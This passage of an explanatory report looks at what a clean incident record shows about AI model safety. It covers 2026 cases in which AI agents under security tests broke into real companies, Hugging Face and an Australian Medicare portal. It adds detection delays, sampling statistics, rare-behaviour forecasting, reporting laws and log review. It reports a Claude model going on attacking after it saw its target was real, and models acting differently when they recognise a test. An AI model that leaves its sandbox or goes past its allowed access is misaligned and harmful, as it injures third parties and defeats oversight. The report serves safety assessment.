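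Google's delay in disclosing the events was partly its own choice. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular, the company that ran the test, told the affected developers in late July. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident in the same group of tests, which it made public six days later. Google took about seven weeks to confirm the events, and did so only after a Wall Street Journal report. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) dates the confirmation to 18 September.

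In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and a new internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed another four, two of which it rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they occurred (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

All the events in the table happened during training or testing, several of them with the usual safeguards switched off, so they can't provide an incident rate for deployed models. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. But the events show how long an intrusion can go unnoticed even when a developer or its contractor holds a complete log of the run. When a customer runs a model on its own systems, the developer may see much less.

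### What the public record showed on 1 July

By 1 July, the earliest Claude intrusion, the Gemini intrusions and the Medicare breach had all happened, but none was public. An assessor who read the public record that day could have concluded that the leading developers' agents had stayed inside their test environments.

Anthropic's later review makes it possible to check that conclusion. The company examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Suppose the assessor had known that figure and taken the absence of reports to mean that no run had gone wrong. The zero-failure bound would have put the rate below one in 47,000. Anthropic found six affected runs, or one in 23,500, twice the assessor's limit. (Some of the runs may have taken place after 1 July, so the comparison is approximate.)

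If she had allowed for a 20% chance of detection, her limit would have been one in 9,400, and the observed rate would have been within it. But she would have been lucky, because neither Anthropic nor its contractor had detected any of the six until 23 July. With a chance of detection close to zero, no number of months without a reported incident would have supported a limit.

Reporting delays also mean that a lack of public reports is no evidence about a model's most recent runs. Suppose a model completes 10 million runs a month for six months, and incidents take 100 days to become public. By the end of the six months, only runs from the first 80 days, about 27 million of the 60 million, could have led to a public report. A model that its developer replaces quickly may have no usable record. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, a shorter interval than any of the first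 three delays in the table. If incidents with GPT-6 Astra took as long to become public as those three did, the lack of public reports when its successor was released would have been no evidence that GPT-6 Astra was safe.

### Why nobody noticed

Developers can't rely on victims to report intrusions. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had entered, and neither had detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the Medicare breach. Hugging Face did notice, but it runs a large technical platform. A small company with weak security is easier to enter and less likely to notice.

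Real intrusions are also hard to find in the logs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a security evaluation instructs a model to attack something, so the logs are full of suspicious activity and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of it. The real intrusions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Each assessment involved at least thousands of simulations, and developers typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours.

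A spot check could easily have missed the failures Anthropic reported. Six of 141,006 runs were affected, so an auditor who read 10,000 transcripts at random would have had a 64% chance of finding none of them. She would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Four of the six runs came from a single test scenario and affected the same organisation, so the failures were less spread out than a calculation that treats runs as independent assumes. An auditor who missed that scenario could have found only the other two runs.

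The developers' clean records were not independent either. Irregular had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and it attributes their disclosures to the same issue. An assessor who treated the lack of reported incidents at each of the four companies as separate evidence would have counted one undetected mistake four times. The searches also had a common cause. One victim noticed an intrusion in July, and within a few weeks incidents had become more likely to be detected across the industry.

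Even after someone recognises an incident, the report may not reach the people who need it. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in the statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Assessors should therefore treat the first description of an incident as provisional.

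Better monitoring can considerably shorten the time before an incident becomes known. The UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers three days after its test began and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff to review it. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a hearing in Sydney that new measures had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. If these measures work as described, a month without reported incidents is much stronger evidence of safety after their introduction than before it, and an assessor should not add the two together.

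### Which risks a deployment record can inform

A deployment record is good evidence about failures that are frequent and visible. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days of finishing the update because so many users encountered it. If a chatbot gave an obviously absurd answer once in 1,000 conversations, its developer would hear of it almost at once, so a month without such reports is strong evidence that it doesn't fail that often. The record is also evidence against frequent large disasters. A model that caused mass casualties once in a million conversations would have done so many times by now, and somebody would have noticed, even if finding the cause took a while.

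The same reasoning provides little assurance about rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer wants at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe over a successor's 100 million runs. The rate must then be no higher than one in 10 billion runs. Even with perfect detection and an unchanged model, establishing that with 95% confidence requires 30 billion comparable runs without a catastrophe.

A predecessor's record also doesn't cover harm that it was unable to cause. According to Irregular, the site entered in most of its incidents lacked several common security measures, so most leading models could easily exploit it. An older and weaker model might have tried the same thing, failed, and left a clean record. Anyone relying on that record would expect the successor to show restraint, when the older model had only lacked skill. As with Ariane 5, a more capable successor reaches situations that its predecessor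 never encountered.

Models that are able to cause harm may also react differently to the same kind of situation. All three Claude models had been told that they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, and Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. The incidents are still a good reason not to assume that one model's record applies to another. Developers also can't safely use test results to fill gaps in a deployment record if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

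### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A developer can learn more from a limited number of runs by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving, as well as whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so researchers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was even when the model gave a harmless one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds on this. It defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a tiny p, but the paper found that the largest p in a set of queries grows predictably as the set grows.

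Their method converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with that score. The researchers fit a line to the top scores from a small test and extend it to estimate the worst query's score in a much larger deployment.

In an invented example, a developer tries 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability (p) is one in a million and the tenth highest is one in a billion, so a single answer to each query would almost certainly look safe. Between the tenth-highest and the highest query, −ln p falls from 20.7 to 13.8, a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continues, every further tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by 1.5. The worst of a million user queries would then have a −ln p of about 4.1, which is about a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer, although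 the worst query in the test had only a one in a million chance.

Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained, for behaviours that included giving dangerous chemical instructions and taking power-seeking actions. A count of zero failures cannot support a forecast nearly that far beyond the test. But the test queries must come from the same population as the real ones, so the forecast fails if customers start to use the model for something new or if an attacker searches for the worst query. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because a harmful run may involve hundreds of steps and many possible routes, and their combined probability is hard to calculate.

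In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a related problem, how to estimate the probability that a small language model will produce an output too rare to appear in a random sample. They tested two kinds of method. Importance sampling oversamples inputs that look likely to produce the output, then gives those results less weight to correct for the oversampling. The other method extrapolates from a pattern in the model's internal calculations. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

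Either approach needs access to the model itself, so outside assessors usually can't apply it to a commercial product. The forecasts also apply only to the model the researchers examined, so a developer would have to repeat the work on its successor. This would still be far quicker than waiting for the successor to build up a service record.

### What the reporting duties cover

Laws that require developers to report incidents could raise the reporting probability. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Some incidents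 fall outside these categories. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the deadlines did not apply when OpenAI's models affected a German wiki.

California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting.

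The California law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers unauthorised access to a model's parameters or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Nobody was hurt in the intrusions of 2026, and the companies' accounts do not describe deception of that kind, so the law probably did not require reports of them. This seriously limits what a lack of reported incidents can show, because such near misses are far more common than catastrophes and would reveal problems much sooner.

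The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia, but the breach would still have gone undiscovered for 54 days. The law would have changed almost nothing for the Claude incidents, because Anthropic published within a week of finding them. It would have made the most difference to Google's seven-week delay. A developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report, so a duty to report gives developers a reason not to look unless they also have a duty to monitor.

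Assessors will see only part of what developers report. From 2027, California's emergency office will publish annual summaries that combine the incidents and remove identifying details, according to *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Readers can learn from these that critical incidents occurred, but probably not which model caused them. The rules may change. In November 2026, California recommended further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it would support mandatory disclosure.

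### Logs and retrospective reviews

Anthropic and OpenAI could find old incidents only because they had kept the logs. If OpenAI had deleted its June logs after 30 days, its August review would have found nothing, and the Medicare breach might have stayed unknown. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, logs from those systems must be kept for at least six months, which would cover every delay in the table. But keeping logs reduces privacy, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. An assessor should leave those conversations out of the exposure unless the customer monitors them itself.

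A lack of reported incidents is much better evidence when someone has reviewed past records for them. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites. Suppose there were 200 million transcripts and the review would have caught half of any such breaches. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is then three in 100 million transcripts. But few of those transcripts would have involved a reason for the model to visit an Australian government site, so the rate among the relevant ones could be much higher.

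The figure of one half in that calculation is invented, and the companies haven't published real ones. They could measure the real figure by seeding the logs with disguised copies of known incidents. OpenAI's review spanned billions of runs, so people can't have read more than a tiny fraction of them. The result therefore depends mostly on how well the software picks out suspicious runs. Anthropic first searched for runs in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. A search like that could find nothing even if the model had caused other kinds of harm.

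### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents collect what reaches the news. The AI Incident Database relies on reports that volunteers submit and editors check, while the OECD runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically. Incidents that no journalist covers are usually missing from both, as are most harms that nobody traces to a model.

Entry dates can also mislead. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, is dated 1 September but covers events between April and July. An assessor who sorted incidents by entry date would place these events in the wrong month and perhaps under the wrong version of the model.

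Counting incidents is harder still. Irregular's faulty test led to disclosures by four developers, so a database could record one incident, four, or one for every organisation that a model entered. Irregular gave no total and, as The Record noted, used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead. Two databases could therefore give different totals for the same events, and both could be correct.

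Incident databases don't record how many runs produced the incidents they list. If one model has ten entries and another has none, the first may simply have a thousand times as many users. To estimate an incident rate, an assessor would need the model version, the dates each incident occurred and was discovered, and the number of comparable runs, which developers rarely publish.
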